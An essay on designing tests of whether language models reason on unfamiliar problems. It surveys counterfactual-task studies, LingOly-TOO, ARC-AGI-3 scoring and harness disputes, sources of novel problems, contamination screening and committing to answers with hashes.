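In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a rule in each of 11 tasks, most of which models handled well. Models had to add in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and three other models did much worse under the changed rules, although they usually stayed above chance. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

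A model might fail because it ignored the new rule, so the researchers added a comprehension check, a much easier question that also depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next, such as 50 after 48. If a model passes this check and still gets the sums wrong, it has probably understood the instruction but cannot apply it reliably.

Scores also depended on how common the altered rule was. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarely used. But models that were good at the ordinary task were usually also good at the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that the same model both reasons and recites, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two it does.

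More recent experiments differ on how much of this remains when only the names change. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that nearly all the models it tested scored at least ten points lower at predicting what a program does when its variables and functions were renamed. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) replaced the symbols in the formal rules of 35 games and found only a mild drop. The hardest replacements were ordinary dictionary words, probably because their usual meanings clashed with the rules. A designer who renames things should therefore use neutral invented words, because misleading real words add a separate difficulty.

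### The matched-pair design

All these experiments compare performance on familiar and less familiar material. The comparison is cleanest when each problem has two versions that need the same reasoning, one presented in familiar terms and the other in unfamiliar terms. Researchers then measure how far scores drop on the unfamiliar version.

Suppose a tester has 200 such pairs, and a model gets 180 familiar versions right (90%) and 150 unfamiliar ones (75%). The pairs might divide like this:

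| | Unfamiliar version right | Unfamiliar version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar version right | 144 | 36 |
| Familiar version wrong | 6 | 14 |

The drop is (36 − 6)/200, or 15 percentage points. Only the 42 pairs with one right and one wrong answer give evidence about the effect of dress, and the standard error is √(36 + 6 − 30²/200)/200, about 3.1 points. If the same scores came from two separate sets of 200 problems, the standard error would be about 3.7 points, and the sets might also differ in difficulty. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of an earlier benchmark, CofCa, which used one set of documents for factual questions and another for fictitious ones. The difference between the sets could have explained the whole gap in scores.

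Some of the model's 15-point drop may occur because the unfamiliar version is harder for anyone, not because the model depends on familiar material. Suppose people who know neither version score 60% on the one familiar to the model and 54% on the other. Subtracting their 6-point drop leaves 9 points for the model. But this assumes that the extra difficulty lowers people's and models' scores by the same number of points, and it may not. The model's error rate rose from 10% to 25%, two and a half times as high, while people's rose from 40% to 46%. It is best to report both the difference in points and the change in error rates.

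Several other things can cause a drop:

- The model misread the new rule, which a comprehension check can reveal.
- The disguise damaged the problem or made the recorded answer wrong.
- The new words carry misleading meanings.
- Models read text in chunks called tokens, and unusual spellings break into unhelpful ones.

A small drop in score can also mislead. If a model already fails nearly every problem, its score can't fall much further, and a version that the designer thought unfamiliar may be common in the training material.

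### Disguised languages

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one of the most careful uses of the design, started from 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each puzzle gives words or phrases in a usually obscure language, with translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar. A model that already knows the language can skip that, so the researchers replaced the letters of each language using rules that specialists wrote by hand, and made up to six disguised versions of each puzzle.

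The rules had to preserve the pattern that solvers need to find. In Turkish, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* when the last vowel before it is e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. Scrambling the vowels freely would break these pairs and might make the puzzle unsolvable, so the disguise could only exchange whole pairs. Two medallists from the international contest checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still solved the puzzles.

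The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles, while the top score on the disguised ones was 0.48, by GPT-5. The researchers also gave six of the easier puzzles to 172 people, each of whom saw either an original or a disguised one. People scored 5.7 points lower on the disguised versions. On the same six puzzles, the models scored 8.6 points lower on average, but the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, dropped by only 5.8, about the same as people. Nobody tested people on the harder puzzles, so it is unclear how much of the models' overall drop reflects a reliance on knowing the language.

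Some of the drop in scores on the disguised puzzles probably comes from the models' prior knowledge of the languages. On the harder puzzles, the drops were larger for languages with more speakers. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve a puzzle, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, in some cases by translating English sentences directly into Welsh, but only 2% of the disguised ones. The drop also appeared on five puzzles from the 2025 contest that were not yet online. The models could not have memorised those answers, so knowledge of the languages is the more likely cause. The researchers also tested whether tokenisation caused the drop by making a model read the text letter by letter. This did not help, but the model scored below 0.09 in every condition, so the test is weak.

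### Newer models

The LingOly-TOO results include no models from after 2025. Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles about famous subjects, with 12 questions about each. They replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones but kept the relationships between them, so that the numbers of injured and dead still added up to the number of casualties. Claude drafted the questions and annotations, and people had to correct almost half of the question-answer pairs.

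Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.67% on the real documents and 92.30% on the fictitious ones, a drop of only 3.37 points that multiplied its error rate by 1.78. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the substitutions, all nine models scored significantly lower on the fictitious documents. They rarely gave the real-world answer from memory, since only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to those questions matched it. Familiarity helped the models in some way that the experiment could not identify.

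In the three models whose results the paper details, accuracy fell until the researchers had replaced about half of a problem's facts, then partly recovered as they replaced more. A problem with half its facts replaced may therefore test how a model handles conflicts between real and invented facts more than how it reasons about new material.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the answer involves no trick. Across 30 such pairs, nine models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. The 100 human participants averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions, so the altered riddles were not inherently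 harder. The more of an original riddle a model could recite from its opening words, the worse it did on the altered version.

This is strong evidence that familiar wording can trigger the wrong approach, but it has limits. The researchers ran every model with extended reasoning off and asked for a one-sentence explanation. Even under those conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the altered riddles. The two versions also require different kinds of thinking by design, so the drop measures how well a model notices a change rather than how well it applies the same reasoning to a problem that looks different.

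### The "mirage" study

Researchers can also get around the secrecy of training data by training the models themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its steps before it answers. They trained their models on two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row.

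The models got every step and answer right on combinations of operations from the training data. The share of fully correct solutions fell to 0.01% when the test used a new combination of operations they had seen, and to zero when it used an operation they had never seen.

Some models were trained on the two operations in one order and tested on them in the other. All their final answers were correct because the order doesn't affect the result, but all their written steps were wrong. They would have scored 100% if graders checked only the answers and 0% if graders read the reasoning.

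One objection is that these models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained only on letter strings. They had little chance to learn that operations can be recombined, whereas a commercial model has been trained on many texts in which people recombine them. Zhao and colleagues answer that two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, showed similar trends after further training on the letter strings. But that training may have taught the models narrow habits, and both are small by current standards.

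Their theory also doesn't show that a model will fail on material far from its training data. They prove that a model's expected error on a test is at most its training error plus 2BΔ plus a small sampling term. Here B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how far the test material differs from the training material, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This is only an upper limit, so the error can be small even when Δ is large. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least B, so any possible error is consistent with it.

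*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction. In a small experiment, a model trained by trial and reward on problems of at most four steps generalised to problems of up to 11. Longer chains of a known step are less novel than new operations, but Zhao and colleagues had found failures on longer chains too, so the way a model learns evidently matters. The mirage study is good evidence that a model can reach correct answers through bad reasoning, and that it can know all the parts of a problem but fail when they are combined in new ways. It provides little evidence about how far today's largest systems can go. The original proof that ProofCouncil found for Problem 5 of First Proof is better evidence on that.

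### Can anyone show that a problem is new?

Zhao and colleagues could calculate the distance between the training data and the test because they created both. Nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial model, and the training data is so large that almost anything might be in it. Wu and colleagues concede that they can never be certain how rarely their altered rules appear in a model's training data. This is more worrying because Zhao and colleagues found that models quickly learned a previously unseen combination once it appeared in about 0.015% of their additional training examples. A sceptic can therefore respond to any success by saying that the model was probably trained on something similar.

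No test can refute this, but a useful test doesn't have to. It needs to state clearly what is new about the problems and include a check that could have shown the statement to be wrong. For example, *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes a version of GSM8K with redefined arithmetic operators. A contamination check on four small open models flagged between 21.2% and 78.1% of the original problems, depending on the model, and none of the redefined ones. This supports the claim that the models had not memorised the new text. It doesn't show, and doesn't need to show, that they had never met redefined operators.

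Testers can also vary familiarity without seeing the training data. The number of people who speak a language is a rough guide to how much text a model has read in it, and base 16 probably appears in the training data more often than base 11 because programmers use it. If scores rise with these estimates of familiarity, familiarity is probably helping. If scores stay level across a wide range, the sceptic's explanation becomes less plausible.

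The reply is weakest for a domain with its own concepts. Overlap searches can find a sentence or a theorem, but they may miss an idea that exists in another field under another name. Matched pairs don't help much either, because a familiar version with the same solution would mean the concepts were not new. The best available check is a specialist's written account of the step that known methods don't supply, which First Proof required from its contributors before the test.

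Hidden overlap usually makes a problem easier, so it casts more doubt on successes than on failures. Claims of success therefore need more careful wording. "The system proved an unpublished theorem whose key step neither its author nor a literature search could find in earlier work" is better than "The system can reason about things it has never seen", because others can check only the first claim, and perhaps overturn it by finding the earlier work.

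## Where new problems come from

Nobody can prove that a problem is new to a commercial model, but some sources of problems provide much stronger evidence than others. The table compares six sources, and its cost column excludes grading.

| Source | How sure the novelty is | Qualified graders | Cost to make | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished research | High for the result, uncertain for the method | A few specialists per problem | Low, if the research is already done | Months, until publication |
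| Private professional material | High for the facts, low for the methods | Plenty, in the same profession | Moderate, mostly removing confidential details | As long as it stays private |
| Little-documented languages | High until the documentation goes online | Very few | Years of fieldwork, usually already done | Until models train on the documentation |
| Obscure programming languages | Low for the language, higher for the tasks | A program can run the code | Low | Until developers train for them |
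| Invented rule systems and games | High for each item, falling for the format | Anyone who masters the rules, or a program | From an afternoon to a whole game studio | Months, once the format is public |
| Problems no human has solved | Certain for the answer, uncertain for the method | A program, for suitable problems | High to find, low to run | Until someone solves them |

### Unpublished and private work

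Unpublished research, which First Proof used, provides problems with little extra work because researchers have already solved them for other reasons. Colleagues in the same field can grade the answers. The main constraint is that a mathematician has only a few suitable results at any time and wants to publish them, so a test can't be very large or be delayed for long.

Private professional material, such as legal memos, engineering reports and internal analyses, is far more plentiful. Epoch AI mentions a staff member who tried to get AI to do his own job. One task was to reproduce the interactive web page of an economic model, and another was to analyse a dataset and write an article about it. These are excellent problems for a firm deciding whether to use a model for such work.

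Problems taken from client files are weaker evidence of how an AI reasons in unfamiliar domains, because it may have learned the profession's methods from textbooks even if it has never seen the client's facts. Removing names and figures can also remove a fact the answer depends on. The answer on file may itself be wrong, since it records only what someone decided at the time.

### Languages with few speakers

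Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a small set of translated sentences, then asked for translations in both directions. They scored the output from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how closely the short runs of characters in a translation match those in a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had.

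In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model had learned the language from the book's explanation of its grammar. They gave models either the book's translated example sentences or its grammatical explanations, and almost all of the improvement came from the example sentences. A conventional translation model that they trained further did about as well as a large language model with the book.

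The domain was new, but the test measured how well a model learns from paired sentences, although it seemed to measure how well the model applies stated rules in an unfamiliar setting. Learning from paired sentences is a real ability, but it is closer to pattern matching. Anyone who supplies reference material with a test can check for this problem by removing one part of the material at a time and seeing which removal lowers the score.

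Finding graders is harder, because only Kalamang speakers and a handful of linguists can judge a translation. That is one reason for using an automatic score. Kalamang is also a less novel test now, since its grammar is free to read online and newer models may well have trained on it.

### Languages with few programmers

Obscure programming languages avoid the shortage of graders because a computer can run the program and check its output. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, each a single character. To add one number to its neighbour, a programmer writes `[->+<]`, which means "until this cell is zero, subtract one from it, move right, add one, move back". Programmers already know how to add, so the difficulty is in doing familiar things with so few commands.

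In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) reported that leading models that scored 85% to 95% on ordinary programming benchmarks solved at most 11% of equivalent problems in five such languages. These figures date from early 2026 and are a poor guide to models released since.

Manuals and interpreters for these languages are online, so the languages are rare rather than new. The tester also has to decide which tools to allow. A model that can run code could write the solution in Python, then write a translator that turns it into Brainfuck. This clever approach may be exactly what an employer would want, but it lets the model avoid reasoning in the unfamiliar language, and a program that checks only the output would still give it full marks.

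### Problems no human has solved

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems collects mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a program can check. Suitable problems typically require finding an object, such as a network with certain properties. This may be very hard, but a computer can quickly check whether a proposed object has those properties. A problem that requires proving that no such object exists is usually unsuitable.

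The collection of open problems was created because there were too few hard problems with known answers. Experts wrote and solved the problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's most difficult regular set, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it. The first of the open problems to be solved was a question about hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. GPT-5.4 Pro solved it in March 2026.

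Epoch AI concedes that such a collection may not produce a meaningful percentage and treats each problem as a case study, which seems right. A model that solves none of the problems may have come close on several or understood nothing, and the program gives the same result in both cases. The only human score available for comparison is zero.

Unsolved problems are also a less secure source than they looked. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics for over a century. A designer who wants problems that will stay unsolved for years can no longer rely on how long people have been stuck on them.

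### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The remaining source is invention, and ARC-AGI-3 is its best-documented example. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the benchmark on March 25, 2026. It consists of 135 handmade games. Each player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no instructions, rules or stated goals. They have to discover what the controls do and how to win, then apply what they learned to harder levels.

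A game can't be new in every respect, or nobody could begin to play it. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists what the designers could assume:

- objects hold together, persist and collide;
- simple geometry, such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside;
- everyday physics, such as gravity and bouncing;
- some objects act with intent and pursue goals.

The games could not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". Each game also had to combine several mechanics, and its first level served as an easy tutorial.

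The designers checked that the games differed by asking whether one program could solve two of them in at most half the combined length of two separate solvers. If so, the games were probably too alike. This test is lenient. If each game needs a 200-line program, a pair fails only when a joint program needs 200 lines or fewer, which means that a solver for one game is almost a solver for the other. Two games that shared half their logic would need about 300 lines together and would pass.

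The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models through their developers' servers, and keeps the last 55 for its annual competition. The unpublished games are harder, and the designers deliberately gave them mechanics that overlap little with the public ones. They had learned to do this from the two earlier ARC benchmarks. When they tested Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, its reasoning used the benchmark's own number code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material.

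### Testing the games on the public

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Each participant received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per game solved. The organisers did not tell them that the study was related to AI. About ten people tried each game, once each, and a game qualified only if at least two of them independently finished every level.

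This is the basis for the launch slogan that humans score 100%. It means that every game is solvable by some ordinary people, which rules out impossible or broken games, but not that an ordinary person solves every game. In the results ARC Prize released for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players solved the easiest game, while only two of 14 solved one of the hardest.

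### The efficiency score

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs, on the theory that someone who understands a game wastes few moves. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a, the system scores (h/a)² on that level, with a cap on the extra credit for beating the baseline. Thinking does not count as an action, and neither does using tools that don't affect the game.

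Squaring penalizes extra actions heavily. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so a system that plays the first three levels at the human baseline and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, about 29%. If it takes twice as many actions on those levels, it scores about 7%. To save money, the testers stop a run on any level after five times the human median number of actions. A system can therefore get a very low score whether it clears some levels slowly or clears none.

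At launch, the human baseline, h, was the second-best human result on each level. In April ARC Prize changed it to the median among people who completed the level. The old baseline had rewarded luck, because on at least one level players could lose the chance at the lowest action count through an early choice they had to make without enough information. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 41 and 60 actions. A system that takes 30 actions scores (24/30)², or 64%, against the second-best player, but 100% against the median. In practice, the new baseline and a higher cap on level scores together raised results by only about half a percentage point.

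The median for each level still includes only players who completed it, not those who gave up or ran out of time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scores 50% there might therefore be doing about as well as the average tester, even though the official scale sets human performance at 100%.

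### From under 1% to 99.9%

At launch the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and the next generation did no better. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded runs for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that the models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They also kept mistaking the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. It made no progress with the same theory on the second level, where the real mechanic mattered. Recordings are useful for catching such errors, because the first-level score alone would have suggested that the model understood the game.

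Then the scores rose very quickly:

| 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's minimal harness | Harness with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

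The second column of scores exists because of a dispute in July. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open mathematical problems, could barely play these games. It found that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

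According to The Decoder, Chollet responded that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed. General settings that any customer can switch on were acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both a minimal harness and a "Provider Adapter". In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the minimal harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

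With the minimal harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned before acting, ranging from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with extended reasoning off. Evidently, Astra mainly lacked memory when it used the minimal harness. The best adapter run cost about $18,800, compared with $26,100 for the best minimal run. The adapter run covered 55 games at about $340 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

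Which result to use depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know what a model can do in ordinary use should let it retain its reasoning, as people do. The minimal harness is better for comparing models under identical conditions, but it may favour a model that writes good notes.

### New games in a familiar format

Better memory settings can't explain the whole rise, because the top score under the minimal harness alone went from 0.50% to 62.7% in just over five months. The models had improved, but it is harder to tell whether they improved at unfamiliar problems in general or at ARC-AGI-3 games in particular.

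By September the format of the games in the semi-private set was familiar, although the individual games were new. Anyone could study 25 examples, and players had completed over a million runs by May. Every game has the same grid, the same few controls, a gentle first level and a series of harder ones. A player who knows this has a considerable advantage over the people who came to the testing centre. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper anticipated this problem, which it calls domain-specific overfitting. A developer could generate large numbers of similar games and train a model on them, or build general advice about such games into a harness. The paper also reports that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Researchers had built the harnesses in that trial around only three games.

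Later work shows how much preparation can raise scores. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99% with no change to the models themselves. In their harness, the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. But they used the public games, which are easier and open to inspection, and they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score. The foundation has itself released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

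The annual competition is stronger evidence because it uses hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It used an openly available model on one graphics card, without internet access, and its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. By contrast, several capable models that ran without such a system still scored under 6% in the autumn, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. One of them, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at one ARC format doesn't guarantee skill at the next.

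None of this shows that OpenAI trained Astra on lookalike games, and some evidence suggests it did not. The private games have mechanics that the public ones lack, so memorising the 25 public examples would not be enough to solve them. Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, which would be hard by trial and error. In its notes, Astra recorded the state of each game in a compact shorthand of its own.

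ARC Prize sees the result as a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and as meaningful progress towards generalisation. It does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it notes that the games are deterministic, with fixed goals and a narrow format. It also found that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won.

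This is a reasonable reading, but the post does not address whether Astra's training included similar games, so the safe conclusion is only that Astra can work out the rules of a grid game it has never seen. To support a broader conclusion, a tester could give the same model an equally unfamiliar system in another form, such as a written legal code or a set of chemical symbols with invented rules, before anyone has published an example.

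ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for AI systems for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for little more than one, and ARC-AGI-3 for about five months. ARC Prize is responding by changing the format again. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### A small invented domain

An invented domain can be as simple as three rules about imaginary objects called plims, which carry notches and change only when two of them meet.

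1. When two plims with different numbers of notches meet, the one with fewer gives one notch to the other.
2. When two plims with the same number of notches meet, each loses one notch.
3. A plim with no notches disappears.

Three plims have 2, 2 and 3 notches. Can they meet in some order that makes all three disappear?

The answer is no, and reaching it takes two inferences. Rule 1 leaves the total number of notches unchanged and rule 2 reduces it by two, so no meeting can change whether the total is odd or even. If all the plims disappeared, the total would be zero, which is even, but it starts at 7, so at least one plim always remains.

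"No" alone should earn almost nothing, since a guess is right half the time. A grader should look for a statement that covers every possible meeting, and so deals with both rule 1 and rule 2, and for the link between that statement and the total of zero. A common mistake would be to try three or four orders, find a plim left over each time and conclude that this always happens. The conclusion is true, but a few examples don't prove it. A complete list of possible orders is a valid proof and deserves full marks, even if the designer was expecting the argument about odd and even numbers. The list is short, and every order on it ends with a single plim of 3, 5 or 7 notches. The designer can confirm this with a few lines of code before using the problem.

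A comprehension check could ask what happens when plims with 2 and 3 notches meet. (They become 1 and 4.)

Two follow-up questions make it harder to succeed with a half-remembered trick. If the plims start with 1, 2 and 3 notches, all of them can disappear. When the first meets the second, two plims with 3 notches each are left, and these wear each other down to nothing. If the plims start with 2, 2 and 2, the total is again 6, but they cannot all disappear. The first meeting must produce 1, 1 and 2. If the two smaller plims then meet, they vanish and leave one plim with 2 notches. If one of them meets the larger plim instead, 1 and 3 remain, and these then become a single plim with 4. A model that has learned the rule "odd totals fail, even totals work" will get the second question wrong.

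The plims are new, but the odd-or-even argument is standard in mathematics competitions, so the first question tests whether a model can recognise a known method under unfamiliar rules. The last question tests slightly more, because that method doesn't answer it and the solver has to return to the rules. A domain with its own concepts would need many more questions like the last one.

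## Screening problems for overlap and keeping them secret

Unlike the plims, which their designer invented, a problem from research or professional work may already be partly public. Its author may have presented it at a seminar or posted a draft, or someone else may have published the key idea years ago. Organisers have to check for this before the test and avoid revealing more of the problem themselves.

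### Five screening steps

Screening starts with rules for the people who supply the problems. First Proof told its contributors to keep their problems away from AI systems outside approved trials. SOOHAK, a set of 439 new mathematics problems, required every contributor to confirm that they had worked without AI help, and it excluded anyone caught submitting problems written by a language model, according to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution*. Such problems are suspect because they may be variations on something in the training material. These rules prevent new leaks but don't catch old ones, such as the proof sketch on Martin Hairer's homepage that spoiled a problem in First Proof's February round.

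Next, an expert other than the contributor should search the literature for the method, since the contributor has usually already searched for the result. For example, Problem 1 of First Proof's June batch was to determine whether a certain kind of infinite structure exists, and its two contributors had taken several days to find an example. Abouzaid and colleagues report that one referee thought an expert who knew some recent papers by Turetsky and others could have solved it in a few hours. Three of the four systems passed, and the referees criticised two of them for not citing that work. An expert had refereed the human solution before the test, but only for correctness and clarity. The same person could have looked for earlier uses of the key step with little extra work.

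Deciding whether a problem is too close to existing work takes judgement. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other, it recombines known techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They concede that it can be hard to place a given solution on this spectrum, even when the model is tested under controlled conditions. Their benchmark consists of 68 unsolved problems, so the difficulty arises even when there is no known answer to leak.

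The third step is to have a model with web search look for the answer or a source that leads to it. Models are good at this. First Proof dropped two problems in April, one of them because a model's search found a paper from which the result quickly followed. But the search also shows the problem to the company that runs the model, so organisers should run it under a no-retention agreement, which they generally have to trust the company to keep. First Proof reached its trial models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies, which added another party to trust.

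Fourth, the organisers ask models to solve the problem. These trial runs show whether a model can understand the statement and whether a standard approach is enough. They can also reveal what models already know. The contributors of Problem 9, for example, recorded that Claude Opus, Gemini and ChatGPT all knew the one case already in the literature. A trial misses any solution that takes longer than its time limit. First Proof stopped each trial after 30 minutes, and systems that were later given up to 24 hours solved seven of the ten problems.

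The last step is to search the training text itself, where possible. A text search for long runs of identical words finds copies but misses paraphrases and translations. An embedding search turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for passages with similar numbers. It can find paraphrases, but it also returns a lot of harmless material on the same subject, which somebody has to read.

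Either search can cover the whole training set only if the developer has published it, as the Allen Institute for AI has for its Olmo models. For a commercial model, the best substitute is a public archive of web pages. If the problem turns up there, it is suspect for every model, since developers all train on web pages. Its absence is much weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen it, because a company may also have trained on licensed books, private datasets and text from other models.

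### The bias from trial runs

Trial runs can distort a comparison if the organisers drop every problem that the trial models solve. Suppose models A and B can each solve 80 of 200 candidate problems, including 50 that both can solve. The organisers test only model A and drop the 80 problems it solves. Of the 120 that remain, A can solve none and B can solve 30, so two equally good models score 0% and 25%. In practice A would get a few right on a second attempt, because models are inconsistent, but it would still look worse than B.

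First Proof's June results seem to fit this pattern. Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the organisers had used in the trials, and it solved one problem. The other three systems ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which was not in the trials. Two solved five problems each, and ProofCouncil solved six, or seven by First Proof's October count.

However, the filter can explain only part of that gap. The organisers dropped two candidates after the trials. If Momus would have solved both and the other systems neither, it would still have had only three out of 12, against five to seven for the others, assuming nobody had discarded other problems earlier without saying so. The trials also included GPT-5.5 at high settings, a close relative of GPT-5.5 Pro, and ProofCouncil made some calls to the trial models, so any bias probably affected the other three systems too. Momus's technical faults may also explain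 the gap, and it may have been a weaker system. One run on ten problems can't separate these causes.

The best way to avoid the bias is to drop a problem only for a reason that applies whichever system takes the test, such as a published proof. First Proof excluded two problems, both for reasons of this kind. If a trial model solves a problem with an argument of its own, the problem should stay in the test.

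Organisers who want only problems that defeat current models have two fairer options. They can run the trials on models that they will not test, although relatives of those models will still be at a disadvantage. Or they can give every competitor the same trial, which treats the competitors alike but lowers all their scores. In either case, they should report:

- the trial models, with their settings, time limits and number of attempts;
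- how many candidates they dropped, and why;
- how the final systems do on the dropped problems, as a separate score.

In the example, the separate score would reveal that A and B can each solve 80 of the original 200.

### Committing to the answers

Once the problems are final, the organisers should publish a hash of the answers and the grading standard. This lets others verify later that neither has changed, without revealing anything early. Otherwise a sceptic can say that the organisers adjusted an answer or the standard after seeing what the systems produced.

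1. Put all the solutions and the grading criteria into one file and stop editing it.
2. Generate a long random string, called a salt, and add it to the file.
3. Run the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same one.
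4. Before the test, publish the 64 characters somewhere that records the date and that the organisers can't alter.
5. After the test, publish the file, including the salt. Anyone can then hash it and compare.

The salt matters when answers are short. If the file contained only a whole number below a million, a laptop could hash every candidate within seconds and find the match. Nobody could guess an eight-page proof this way, but adding a salt takes almost no effort.

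The alternative is to publish the solutions as an encrypted file and release the key later, as First Proof did in February. Anyone can keep a copy, so the organisers cannot lose the file or withhold part of it. But with some common encryption methods, a dishonest organiser can prepare a file that decrypts to different texts under different keys. Publishing a hash of the key with the file prevents this.

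Neither method shows that the answers are right or that nobody else has seen them. Organisers could also publish several hashes and later reveal only the most convenient file, so there should be a single hash for the whole set.

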